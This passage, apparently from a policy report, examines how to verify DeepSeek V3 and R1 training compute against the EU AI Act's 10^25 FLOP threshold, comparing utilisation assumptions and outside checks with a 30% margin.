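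The hardware method needs an accurate utilisation figure. V3's pretraining chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs at their 8-bit peak, nearly twice the threshold, but multiplying by 17% utilisation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's figure of 44% is correct for the 16-bit peak, but applying it to the 8-bit peak would give 8.3 × 10²⁴, two and a half times the correct result. Reinforcement learning needs a separate measurement, because applying the pretraining utilisation to R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would overstate that stage's compute about twentyfold. This would add only 5% to the total for V3 and R1, but it would matter more for models with longer reinforcement learning.

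Here is how the outside checks on DeepSeek compare with the 30% margin:

| Check | Gap or spread | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| V3's compute from its architecture, with and without attention | 12% | Yes |
| V3's training speed against Nvidia's H100 result | 19% | Yes |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of R1's reinforcement learning | 3.4 times the disclosed figure | No |
| V3's compute from its benchmark scores | 55-fold range | No |

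The first two checks support V3's total only if DeepSeek reported its token count honestly. Providers know their own counts, so the guidelines can reasonably require an estimate within 30%, but a false count could put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. With attention included, V3 would have crossed that threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, 2.7 times what DeepSeek reported. The Act allows the Commission to request documents from providers, so it could ask for the training logs and checkpoints of models the Act covers. DeepSeek has never had to show anyone these records.
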